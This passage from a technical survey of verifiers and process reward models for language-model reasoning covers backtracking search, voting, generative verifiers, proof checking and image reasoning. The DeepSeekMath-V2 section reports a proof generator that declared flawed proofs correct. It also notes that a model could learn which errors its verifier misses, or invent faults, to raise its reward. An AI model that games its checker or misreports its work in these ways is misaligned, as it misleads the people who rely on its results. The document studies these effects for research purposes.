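Another theorem does not require the final scores to be exact. It assumes only a bound on the average ratio between score and true value, in both directions, over solutions drawn from the target. The resulting guarantee is weaker. Except for solutions that together hold a share δ of the target's probability, no solution becomes rarer than it should be by more than a factor of 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. With H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 192,000. This is still far better than an exponential loss, but the proof requires the search to make a number of moves that grows as H⁵.

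Ordinary training doesn't ensure even this weaker condition, because it usually keeps errors small only on the generator's own samples. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows why small errors there can be useless. Suppose a good solution must begin with 20 particular yes-or-no choices, which the generator makes about once in a million attempts, and 20 further choices decide whether it succeeds. The verifier judges the first half perfectly and gives every ending the same score. Its average error on the generator's samples is about one in a million, because they almost never reach the second half. But at least half of the target's probability lies on one of about a million endings, and neither the generator nor the verifier indicates which one.

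### Parity, brackets and a missing letter

The clearest test used strings of zeros and ones, divided into blocks of four or five bits. The last bit of each block showed whether the bits before it added up to an even number, and a string succeeded only if every block was even. The second-to-last bit of each block decided the result. Small neural networks learned to recognize this result from the last bit well before they learned to predict it, so for much of their training they detected errors one bit too late, as described above. With such a late verifier, stepwise sampling gets about half the blocks wrong and completes ten blocks without an error about once in 1,024 attempts. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found successful strings in less running time, and its advantage grew with string length.

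On most of the other tasks, VGB needed more computation, but its output matched the target more closely. In a version of the sign example with a third, forbidden symbol and 5 to 10 positions, it stayed closer to the target than stepwise sampling did, especially on longer strings.

To test VGB with a language model, the team trained a small transformer from scratch to write balanced brackets, then gave it an opening made only of round brackets, which were rare in its training data. The baselines sampled up to 32 candidate blocks at a time and either kept the highest-scoring one or picked one at random with probability proportional to its score. No setting of either baseline beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

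Qwen2.5 0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, wrote test cases for a Python function. The system checked every finished test exactly, so VGB and stepwise sampling both returned only valid tests. VGB matched the target distribution of test lengths better than stepwise sampling did, with an error of 70 against 92, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects the tests used and in the share of distinct tests (37.4% and 37.0%).

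The same model also wrote English sentences without the letter "e". The usual method bans the letter at each token, which can leave only awkward ways to continue a sentence. VGB used the same rule as its verifier, which needed no training, and could backtrack. GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

These experiments support the mechanism, but they are far from realistic reasoning. The strings had at most 50 symbols, and none of the tasks was a mathematics problem or used a PRM trained on reasoning. The practical version also stops at the first finished solution instead of running for the number of moves in the theorem. The researchers acknowledge that this saves time but can bias the results.

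### Two verifiers and a vote

Fadeeva and colleagues keep the random choice of steps but drop the backtracking. Their method, Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC), generates several independent solutions and takes a vote among them to limit the effect of a bad choice.

VGSC combines the two verifiers that they also compared in beam search, one for step correctness (V) and one for the forecast (Q). The generator proposes one step at a time, and the system accepts it with probability

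w = (V × Q)^α

where α sets how strongly the verifiers steer. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random with weights w/(1 − w). It builds five solutions this way and returns their most common answer. With invented scores, the pencil problem gives:

| Proposed step | V | Q | Accepted, α = 1 | Accepted, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48 − 15 = 33" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% | 46% |
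| A restatement of the problem | 0.98 | 0.40 | 39% | 1% |
| "All 48 pencils go to the three friends" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3% | almost never |

The forecast holds back the restatement. A higher α makes the choice stricter but also leads to more rejected text.

The table gives average accuracy on the same five sets of questions as before, with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The last column gives the estimated computation per question, in trillions of operations.

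| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 25 | 56.2% | 14,778 | 45 |
| Weighted vote among 25 | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253 |
| Beam search on forecasts, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 217 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.9% | 13,839 | 265 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290 |

Much of the improvement over plain beam search comes from the vote. When a beam search guided by step-correctness scores returned the majority answer of its five surviving candidates instead of the top-scoring one, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 57.0%. Using both verifiers in that search raised accuracy to 60.8%, and VGSC's random acceptance added another 2.3 points, for a total of 63.1%. Within VGSC, using both verifiers instead of one added little. At α = 10, accuracy was 61.8% with step correctness alone and 62.4% with the forecast alone.

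VGSC also kept its solutions more varied. On 100 olympiad problems, at least one of its five solutions was correct for 52 problems at α = 5, compared with 43 and 46 for the two kinds of beam search.

The computation figures make VGSC look somewhat more efficient than it was. The two verifiers are identical except in their last four layers, and the estimate assumes they share the computation for the other 24. The researchers' program ran them separately, which by the same formula would bring the total to about 470. Even the lower total of 290 would be enough for a plain majority vote over about 160 solutions instead of 25. Fadeeva and colleagues don't report that comparison.

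The size of the gain depends on the models. With Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, the best VGSC setting reached 63.3%, against 61.1% for the best alternative, but used over twice as much computation. With Gemma 3 4B, VGSC and a weighted vote were about level (70.4% and 70.2%). With much smaller verifiers, VGSC beat a plain vote by 0.7 points and used about a quarter less computation. These comparisons use the best of four values of α, chosen on the test questions, which slightly favours VGSC.

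VGSC's random acceptance also guarantees that accepted steps follow the intended distribution exactly if the scores are exact. The only error then comes from the fallback after five rejections. But VGSC needed this fallback at 46% of steps with α = 1 and 67% with α = 10, so in practice it often just makes a weighted choice among five candidates.

### Wrong answers that score well

Backtracking corrects scores that disagree with later ones, so it has nothing to correct when the verifier overrates a wrong solution from its first mistake to its final answer. Suppose the pencil generator produces its usual mix of answers, 30% of them 11 (the correct answer) and 50% of them 16, and the verifier scores solutions ending in 11 at 0.90, those ending in 16 at 0.95 and all others at 0.10. Without an exact check at the end, VGB's walk settles at 35% correct answers, and more moves only bring it closer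 to that figure.

Stronger guidance makes this worse. If we raise the same final scores to the power α, as VGSC does with its step scores, the share of correct answers falls from 35% at α = 1 to 17% at α = 20. Voting among these solutions makes 16 even more likely. Fadeeva and colleagues derive a general bound for this effect. If the scores of whole solutions are off by at most 10%, the error can misplace up to 5% of the probability at α = 1, but up to 44% at α = 10. They also added random noise to the scores and found that VGSC held up comparatively well, but random noise doesn't consistently favour one kind of mistake.

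They give a real case from a set of science questions, in which the task was to decide whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. A majority vote of the generator's samples got this right. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on whether "pink" was related in meaning to the guide words, so both weighted voting and VGSC answered no. The samples with the right answer also had poor reasoning. One concluded that "pink" would not be on the page but then chose "yes", and the verifier scored it at 0.001. None of the samples shown used alphabetical order, so the verifier had no sound solution to score highly.

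## Verifiers that write out their reasoning before scoring

Most of the verifiers above read a solution and immediately output a score, with no explanation. They can't spend more computation on a difficult solution than on an easy one of the same length. A generative verifier writes an analysis before giving a verdict. For the pencil problem it might write, "There are 48 pencils, and 15 of them go to the school. This step gives all 48 to the friends, so it is incorrect." The verdict can still be wrong, but the system can spend more computation on a check by making the analysis longer or by running the check several times.

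### Training a reasoning model to check steps

The easiest way to get such a verifier is to ask an existing language model to check a solution. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Process Reward Models That Think* with open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The models often gave no usable verdict. Some solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words in the instructions could change the results by three or four points.

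Their own verifier, ThinkPRM, starts from the same kind of model and adds a small amount of training:

1. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, writes several checks of a solution from PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels. Each check marks every step as correct or incorrect.
2. A filter discards a check if any verdict differs from the human label, if the format is wrong, or if the text is longer than 4,096 tokens.
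3. A reasoning model learns to imitate the 1,000 checks that are left.

These checks cover about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of PRM800K. Training the 14-billion-parameter version took an hour and a half on a single GPU.

The filter needs the step labels. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept a check if its last verdict correctly judged the final answer. This kept almost twice as many checks (128,000 instead of 65,000), but the resulting verifier was substantially worse.

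To get a score, the system lets ThinkPRM finish its check, appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and reads off how probable the model finds "yes" and "no" as the next word:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the two probabilities are 0.72 and 0.08, the score is 0.90. In practice the scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are poor estimates of the chance that a solution is correct. After ThinkPRM marks one step as incorrect, it also becomes more likely to mark later steps as incorrect.

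There are two ways to make the verifier check a solution for longer. The system can sample several independent checks and average their scores, or it can add a phrase such as "Let's verify again" when a check ends and let the verifier continue, for up to four rounds in all. With the same number of tokens, the two methods worked about equally well, though independent checks did slightly better in some cases.

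### Results against verifiers with more labels

ProcessBench is a set of solutions to math problems, each labeled with its first wrong step, if it has one. The table gives F1 on its two hardest parts before and after the fine-tuning. F1 is scored out of 100 and is high only if a verifier both catches flawed solutions and passes sound ones. Random guessing gets 39.1 on the first part and 32.7 on the second.

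| Starting model | OlympiadBench | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 |

Part of this gain comes from learning to finish with a usable verdict. The smallest model failed to do so on more than half of the solutions before training and on about 2% afterwards. The scores before training also depend on the instructions. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained 14B model to look for the first wrong step, it reached 77.7 and 76.6, which cuts the benefit of fine-tuning to about nine points.

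The comparison with verifiers that use less compute is more informative. Khalifa and colleagues trained the same starting models to output a step label directly, with no written analysis, on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM beat these verifiers by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. In best-of-N selection, it did as well or better at every number of samples, both on 100 MATH problems, where the selection was a weighted vote, and on the 2024 AIME. In a beam search with a 3-billion-parameter generator, the 1.5B version led the direct verifier of the same size by about 5 points. With 16 beams, it led the best ready-made PRM in the test by more than 7 points, and averaging four checks per candidate added more than 5 points. Five points in these beam searches is only five problems, but the advantage appears with different generators and kinds of search.

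These comparisons give each verifier the same number of solutions, but ThinkPRM uses far more compute on each one. The 14B version typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check. If a solution is 500 tokens long, checking 32 solutions takes as many tokens as a generator of the same size would need to write 64 to 320 more. Khalifa and colleagues don't report how the direct verifier performs with that larger pool.

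Beam search takes even more compute because the verifier has to check every candidate step. With 16 beams, four candidates per beam and up to 20 steps, a single problem can take 1,280 checks. At 1,000 tokens per check, the verifier generates about 1.3 million tokens for a solution that may be a page long.

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a similar step verifier that also writes and runs a short program to test each step, then uses the output in its judgment. They trained it on 23,000 examples, keeping only those in which labels based on Monte Carlo estimates agreed with a stronger model's verdicts. On ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.2 with one check per step and 80.5 with the average of eight. These numbers aren't comparable with ThinkPRM's on the same benchmark, because the scoring appears to be stricter here. The same model trained on the same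 examples without the written reasoning scored 60.0. Most of the improvement came from the analysis in words. With eight checks, a version trained only on that analysis reached 78.8, while one trained only on code reached 69.6.

The eight-check version also beat a direct PRM with 72 billion parameters, which scored 78.3, but it didn't necessarily use less computation. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, eight checks by the 7B model take more than one reading by the 72B model once each check adds about 30% to the length of the text. An analysis with a program for every step usually adds much more than that.

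### More checks or more answers

A fair test would give two methods the same amount of compute and have one use it to check answers and the other to generate more answers. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) comes close to this with two Google models from September 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The method involves no training. Pro writes 200 solutions to a question. A model then checks each solution up to 50 times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs before looking for errors. The solution's score is the average of the verdicts. If the top three scores are within five percentage points and the answers differ, the model compares the leading solutions in pairs, looking for where they diverge.

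The table shows how many questions each method answered correctly. LiveBench is a set of recent mathematics questions and logic puzzles.

| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote among 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 solutions, Flash checks | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |
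| 200 solutions, Pro checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Checking 200 solutions with Flash costs about as much as a majority vote among 500, whose results should fall between the first two rows. So at roughly equal cost, checking was clearly better on the puzzles, probably better on the AIME, no better or worse on LiveBench Math, and slightly worse on MATH. Each figure comes from a single run.

Checking with Pro gave the best results on all four sets but cost much more. On an AIME question, one check takes about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 solutions 50 times each takes about 130 million tokens, or $650 at the prices of the time. Weeding out poor solutions with a first round of ten checks lowers the cost to about $200 a question, and using Flash for the checks lowers it to $12. On MATH, even Pro checks were worthwhile only with the final comparisons, because without them the method solved 457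 problems, three fewer than the vote.

A larger budget could not have helped voting catch up on the AIME, because a vote converges on the generator's most common answer. Voting among 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than voting among 50. In one AIME question, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. The correct solution scored 0.98 in the checks, while the best-scoring wrong answer got 0.76 and the most common answer, 1, got 0.36.

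So when right answers are rare, written checks can improve results in ways that more votes can't. They were compared only with voting here, so we can't tell from this whether they beat a low-compute learned verifier when both use the same total compute.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

All of these results count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also had people read the reasoning. They define a false positive as a solution that reaches the right answer but contains a serious error or leaves out essential steps.

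One such solution needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model gave the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but still got the right answer, 3. A solution to an AIME problem had seven steps, with headings including "Derive a formula" and "Simplify the formula". It contained no formula but ended with the correct answer, 245.

Wang and colleagues tested best-of-N, weighted voting and tree search with open models. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether a program compared final answers or a person read the solutions. But the gap between the two measures persisted, so extra search did not eliminate false positives, which are solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. These were more common on harder problems. On AIME problems, they were much more common in general-purpose models than in models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with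 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general one with 70 billion.

False positives inflate coverage more than selection accuracy. A problem counts as covered if any of 256 attempts ends in the right answer, even through faulty reasoning, and the rate of false positives was substantially higher among these answers than among the ones that best-of-N returned. Some of the gap between coverage and selection accuracy is therefore not due to verifier errors, because on some problems the pool contains the right answer but no sound solution, as in the question about "pink" and the dictionary.

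GPT-4o and two large open models did poorly when Wang and colleagues asked them to find the false positives. The study did not test models that reason at length before answering, either as generators or as checkers, and newer ones may do better in both roles.

If a user only needs a number, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one does no harm, but it makes a proof invalid. A proof often has no final answer to compare with a reference or vote on, and an exact proof checker can help only after someone has translated the proof into a formal language. A verifier for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose therefore has to judge the argument itself.

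### Checking whole proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks such proofs. Its verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound argument with minor errors or gaps, or 0 for a fatally flawed one. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians score a sample. It then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. A response in the right format earns

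reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

If an expert gives a proof 0, this reward gives the verifier full marks for any analysis that ends in 0, even if every fault it lists is imaginary. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. DeepSeek multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing faults lowers the reward.

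The average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted expert scores as accurately as before. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier was trained to get high grades from it, so some of the rise may not reflect better analyses.

The proof generator posed another problem. When DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team changed this by rewarding honest self-assessment. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the generator's reward. The other 24% depends on whether the generator predicted that score and described the faults accurately. With a faultless description, the rewards are as follows:

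| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the generator claims | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator always gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof fails than for hiding it, and a higher one still for repairing the proof. But the "true" score in this scheme is only the score the verifier assigns, so the generator can also increase its reward by learning which errors the verifier misses.

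As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labels. DeepSeek produced them by running many checks on each new proof and having the meta-verifier confirm the reported faults. If enough confirmed checks agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no check found a real fault, it got a perfect score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. A flawed proof would still have entered the training data with a score of 1 if every check missed its faults.

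For the hardest contest problems, the final model runs a long search in which it plays both parts:

1. Write 64 proofs and check each one 64 times.
2. Keep the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. Pair each of them with eight of its checks, preferring checks that report a fault.
4. Write a revised proof for every pair and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until one proof passes all 64 of its checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

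The first step takes 4,096 checks. Each later round produces 512 revised proofs, which adds 32,768 checks if each proof also gets 64. A problem that runs to the limit would need about half a million checks.

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, partial credit on a fifth | 73.8% |
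| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12, minor errors in the other | 118 of 120 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on that Putnam was 90. Mathematical experts, rather than the contests' own juries, graded the highest-scoring proofs. Shao and colleagues don't say whether these experts were independent of the company, and for another proof benchmark they refer to "our experts". Still, human grades are much stronger evidence than the paper's smaller tests, which DeepSeek's own verifier judged. One showed that up to seven rounds of self-correction improved proofs of olympiad-level problems, and another showed the model ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both tests, the model had been trained to do well by this verifier's standards.

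DeepSeek released the model as well as the method. The paper doesn't report how well the search would do if it used, for example, eight checks per proof and put the saved compute into more proofs, so we can't tell how many of the 64 checks were necessary.

### Repeated checks and the reversal

Repeated checks can counter the decline of best-of-N in large pools if the verifier overrates a wrong answer only by bad luck. They do nothing if it misses the same flaw every time. Suppose that a single check reports a fault in a given proof with a fixed probability, independently of the other checks:

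| Chance that one check reports a fault | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the proof passes all 64 | 100% | 53% | 4% | 0.1% |

If a proof must pass all 64 checks, a flaw that each check has a 10% chance of detecting almost never gets through. A flaw with a 1% chance of detection gets through about half the time, and one that no check can detect always does. False alarms also accumulate. If 5% of checks report a fault in a sound proof, 96% of sound proofs fail, which is one reason to penalise reports of nonexistent faults in training.

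In the earlier hypothetical question, repeated checks that catch nine in ten misleading answers have the same effect as making those answers ten times rarer. The reversal comes only slightly later, but it is much milder.

The limited experimental evidence is consistent with this account. The ThinkPRM study tested ThinkPRM and a direct verifier, both fine-tuned only on math, on 86 physics questions, far from their training data. When the pool grew to 32 solutions, the direct verifier got substantially worse, but ThinkPRM did not and finished 8 points ahead. This is the clearest sign that written reasoning can delay a reversal, although the 8-point gap amounts to about seven questions.

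Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi looked at questions for which the pool contained at least one right answer, leaving out those that a vote already got right. With the number of checks per solution held fixed, the verifier picked the right answer more often as the pool grew, even though there were more rivals. The researchers suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clear and careful argument, which is easier to recognise as correct. However, their pools stopped at 200 solutions, and the 2021 verifier's performance began to decline only at about 400.

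More checking doesn't always improve accuracy. ThinkPRM was about as accurate with four checks per solution as with eight, as we'd expect if it repeats its remaining errors in every check. On 200 olympiad-level solutions, the fine-tuned verifier kept benefiting from longer checks, while the version without fine-tuning got worse beyond about 16,000 tokens.

DeepSeekMath-V2 searched the largest pools, up to about 8,000 proofs for one problem. All 20 problems that the experts marked as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's checks. On the other four, the model typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. Because the same model writes and checks the proofs, it may miss its own errors, and 24 problems are too few to show how often a flawed proof would pass all 64 checks.

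## Checking reasoning about images

In the examples so far, a verifier could read everything it needed as text, but a model answering a question about an image can make a mistake that doesn't show in the text. Suppose a bar chart shows that a shop sold 40 pencils on Monday and 25 on Tuesday. The shop started with 100, so 35 are left. A model answers in three steps: "Monday's bar reaches 40 and Tuesday's reaches 35", "40 + 35 = 75" and "100 − 75 = 25". The first step contains a perception error, a false statement about what the image shows, but the arithmetic after it is correct. Reading both bars correctly and then writing 40 + 25 = 75 would be a reasoning error.

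Without the chart, a bar of 35 is as plausible as a bar of 25, and the steps after it follow logically. The text therefore gives a verifier that attends mainly to it little evidence that this solution is wrong. The table gives invented scores from three verifiers.

| Step | Attends mainly to text | Checks each step against the image | Forecasts the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's bar reaches 35 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
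| 40 + 35 = 75 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 100 − 75 = 25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The second verifier catches the misreading, but averaging the step scores hides much of it. With nine correct arithmetic steps instead of two, the average would rise to 0.89. The forecasting verifier keeps its scores low after the mistake, because correct arithmetic can't fix a wrong starting value. The same problem can affect action verifiers, which read camera images or screens.

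### Labels from 16 continuations

In *VisualPRM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to make forecasts about image questions. They had InternVL2.5, a family of open vision-language models, write four solutions to each question, then divided each solution into at most 12 steps and sampled 16 continuations from each step. The resulting dataset has about 400,000 solutions and 2 million steps, and was later also used to train a verifier called BetaPRM.

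VisualPRM learns only a plus or a minus for each step, not the full Monte Carlo label. A step gets a plus if at least one of its 16 continuations reaches the right answer, so many steps that misread the image still get one. If each continuation has a 10% chance of rereading the chart and recovering, the misread step has an 81% chance of a plus. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing would earn a plus 99% of the time. Only about 10% of the steps got a minus. Wang and colleagues found that a stricter threshold made the verifier worse.

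VisualPRM reads the image, the question and the solution, and scores each step by the probability it assigns to a plus. It scores all the steps in one pass, then averages them to score the solution. With the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 generator and eight solutions per question, averaging the step scores gave 41.1% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for taking the minimum and 35.9% for taking the maximum. The maximum does badly because most solutions, including wrong ones, have an early step that scores close to 1.

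The team also trained a version to predict whether each step raised or lowered the share of successful continuations, similar to the progress measure from Setlur and colleagues. That version reached only 37.4%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels.

### What reranking adds

The main tests used best-of-8 on seven sets of questions in mathematics, logic and university subjects. The table gives average accuracy.

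| Generator | Parameters | One answer | Best of 8 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 8 billion | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5 | 26 billion | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
| InternVL2.5 | 38 billion | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 billion | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 |

VisualPRM helped even a generator almost ten times its size. The two largest InternVL models gained less than the two smaller ones, but size doesn't explain why Qwen gained the least. InternVL models generated the solutions VisualPRM was trained on, so Qwen's answers may have been less like the training data. But the same should be true of MiniCPM's answers, and MiniCPM gained 8 points.

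Much of VisualPRM's gain doesn't require a verifier. With the 8-billion-parameter InternVL generator, majority voting among eight answers scored 2.4 points below VisualPRM, so it achieved about 6 of the 8.4 points gained. An outcome verifier trained on nearly the same data, with one label per solution, scored 1.5 points below VisualPRM.

With 128 answers, VisualPRM's lead grew to 3.1 points over voting and 4.3 over the outcome verifier. The outcome verifier was less accurate with 128 answers than with 64 and had fallen behind voting. As in the text-only experiments by Lightman and colleagues, the verifier trained on step labels was better than the outcome verifier at choosing from a large pool of answers.

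### Finding the wrong steps

Wang and colleagues also built VisualProcessBench, a test of whether a verifier can find every wrong step in a solution. Thirteen people labelled 26,950 steps in 2,866 solutions. The score is the average of the F1 values for correct and incorrect steps, and random guessing gets 50.

VisualPRM scored 62.0, against 60.3 for GPT-4o and 62.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, two leading commercial models of the time. InternVL2.5-8B scored 48.0 because it approved nearly every step, with an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. Using it to verify its own answers raised accuracy only from 32.8% to 33.2%.

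A score of 62 is much closer to chance than to a perfect score. It was enough for useful reranking because choosing among eight solutions only requires the better ones to score higher more often than not. The benchmark doesn't separate perception errors from reasoning errors, so a verifier could do fairly well on it and still fail to catch misread charts.

VisualPRM also helps on text-only problems, raising Qwen2.5-7B from 75.5% to 81.6% on MATH. Some of its benefit on image questions may therefore come from judging the text. Scoring the same solutions without the images would show how much.

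### Training on perception errors

*Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents VL-PRM, a verifier that learns from both kinds of error. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions that first describe the image and then reason about it. The dataset has 290,000 solutions, about two-thirds of them to abstract pattern puzzles. The rest concern charts, diagrams, photographs and simple arithmetic.

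The team sampled 16 continuations per step, as for VisualPRM, but used o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to label each step as correct or incorrect. They discarded solutions that o4-mini labeled correct if the continuations contradicted that label. A verifier trained on o4-mini's labels was substantially better than one trained on labels from continuations alone. The two methods agreed on only about 20% of the incorrect samples.

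Of the errors that o4-mini found, 86% were perception errors. Reasoning errors weren't necessarily rare, because the descriptions came first and o4-mini stopped at the first error, leaving any reasoning errors after a misreading uncounted. The 86% also mostly reflects the pattern puzzles, which supplied 88% of all errors. On the chart questions, 70% of errors were perception errors. In addition, o4-mini can misread images itself.

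To test perception directly, Ong and colleagues took 1,000 correct image descriptions and had GPT-4.1 make a copy of each with one subtle mistake. VL-PRM scored 66.8 with 3 billion parameters and 70.3 with 7 billion. When the training data contained no examples of perception errors, both sizes scored 33.3, the same as a verifier that approves every description.

Leaving out these examples also made selection worse. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the generator and the 7-billion-parameter verifier, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 54.0% to 51.5%, close to the 50.0% for a single answer. With the larger Gemma 3 27B, accuracy fell only from 59.2% to 58.3%, perhaps because a stronger generator misreads images less often. But these were most of the error examples, so leaving them out also gave the verifier fewer mistakes overall to learn from.

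### Steps or whole answers

Ong and colleagues compared three ways to use the same verifier. In step-guided search, the generator proposes several next steps, the system keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. The other two methods generate complete answers, then rank them by the average of their step scores or by a single score for the whole text. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter verifier.

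| Generator | One answer | Step-guided search | Average of step scores | One score per answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.2% | 51.7% | 51.0% | 54.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.7% | 52.1% | 52.7% | 55.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Of the three verifier methods, scoring the whole answer once worked best, even though VL-PRM had learned to score individual steps. Ong and colleagues write that step-guided search was consistently the worst, but with VL-PRM it beat averaging the step scores for two of the three generators.

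Its results varied by task. Among verifier methods, it scored highest with Gemma 3 27B on the pattern puzzles of PuzzleVQA (68.4%, against 67.6% for whole-answer scoring) and narrowly highest with Qwen on the mathematics set MathVista, but majority voting beat it in both cases. It did worse than a single answer with Qwen on algorithmic puzzles (28.0% against 29.9%) and with both Gemma models on MMMU, which requires expert knowledge. When an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B guided its own steps, accuracy fell below that of a single answer on all four benchmarks.

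The researchers suggest that choosing the highest-scoring next step can lead to a worse solution because early errors carry forward. This risk is especially high here because the search keeps only one path and the description of the image comes first. If the verifier gives a misreading the highest score, every later candidate starts from the wrong value. A beam search that keeps several paths could preserve a second reading of the chart, but the experiment didn't test one.

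The figures for whole-answer scoring are slightly inflated, because on each benchmark they come from the better of two versions of the verifier. With a single version throughout, the lead over majority voting is at most 0.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for the smaller Gemma, and the larger Gemma does slightly better with voting. Ong and colleagues argue that verifiers reveal hidden reasoning ability in larger models. For example, Gemma 3 27B rose from 50.8% to 67.6% on PuzzleVQA with a verifier. But majority voting over several sampled answers raised it to 69.8%, so the gain didn't require a verifier.

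They also retested VisualPRM. In the original tests, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MathVista by 2.5 points. In the retest, which averaged step scores in the same way, the changes across four generators ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.3. VisualPRM still raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on PuzzleVQA from 46.2% to 62.9%. The retesting team had a competing verifier and used different instructions for the generator, so the retest shows mainly that these gains depend on the setup.

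### Disagreement as a warning

A system can also check reasoning about images without training a verifier. In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) use one vision-language model as three judges, each with its own instructions. The visual judge scores whether the image supports a step, the logical judge whether the step follows from earlier ones, and the contextual judge whether it stays relevant to the question. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) presents nearly the same method with more extensive tests.

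Each judge gives a score from 0 to 1 without seeing the others' scores. The system then moves the scores towards one another by solving three equations at once, one for each judge:

adjusted score = (average of the other two adjusted scores + λ × raw score) / (1 + λ)

A larger λ keeps a judge's score closer to its raw score. λ is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The solution is a Nash equilibrium of a game that rewards judges for agreeing with each other and for staying near their raw scores. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The system computes the equilibrium without having the judges play the game.

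Disagreement is the average distance of the adjusted scores from their mean. A step passes if the mean is above 0.6 and the disagreement is below 0.1. The first three rows below have the same raw average, 0.70.

| Visual, logical, contextual | Adjusted mean | Disagreement | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | yes |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.11 | no |
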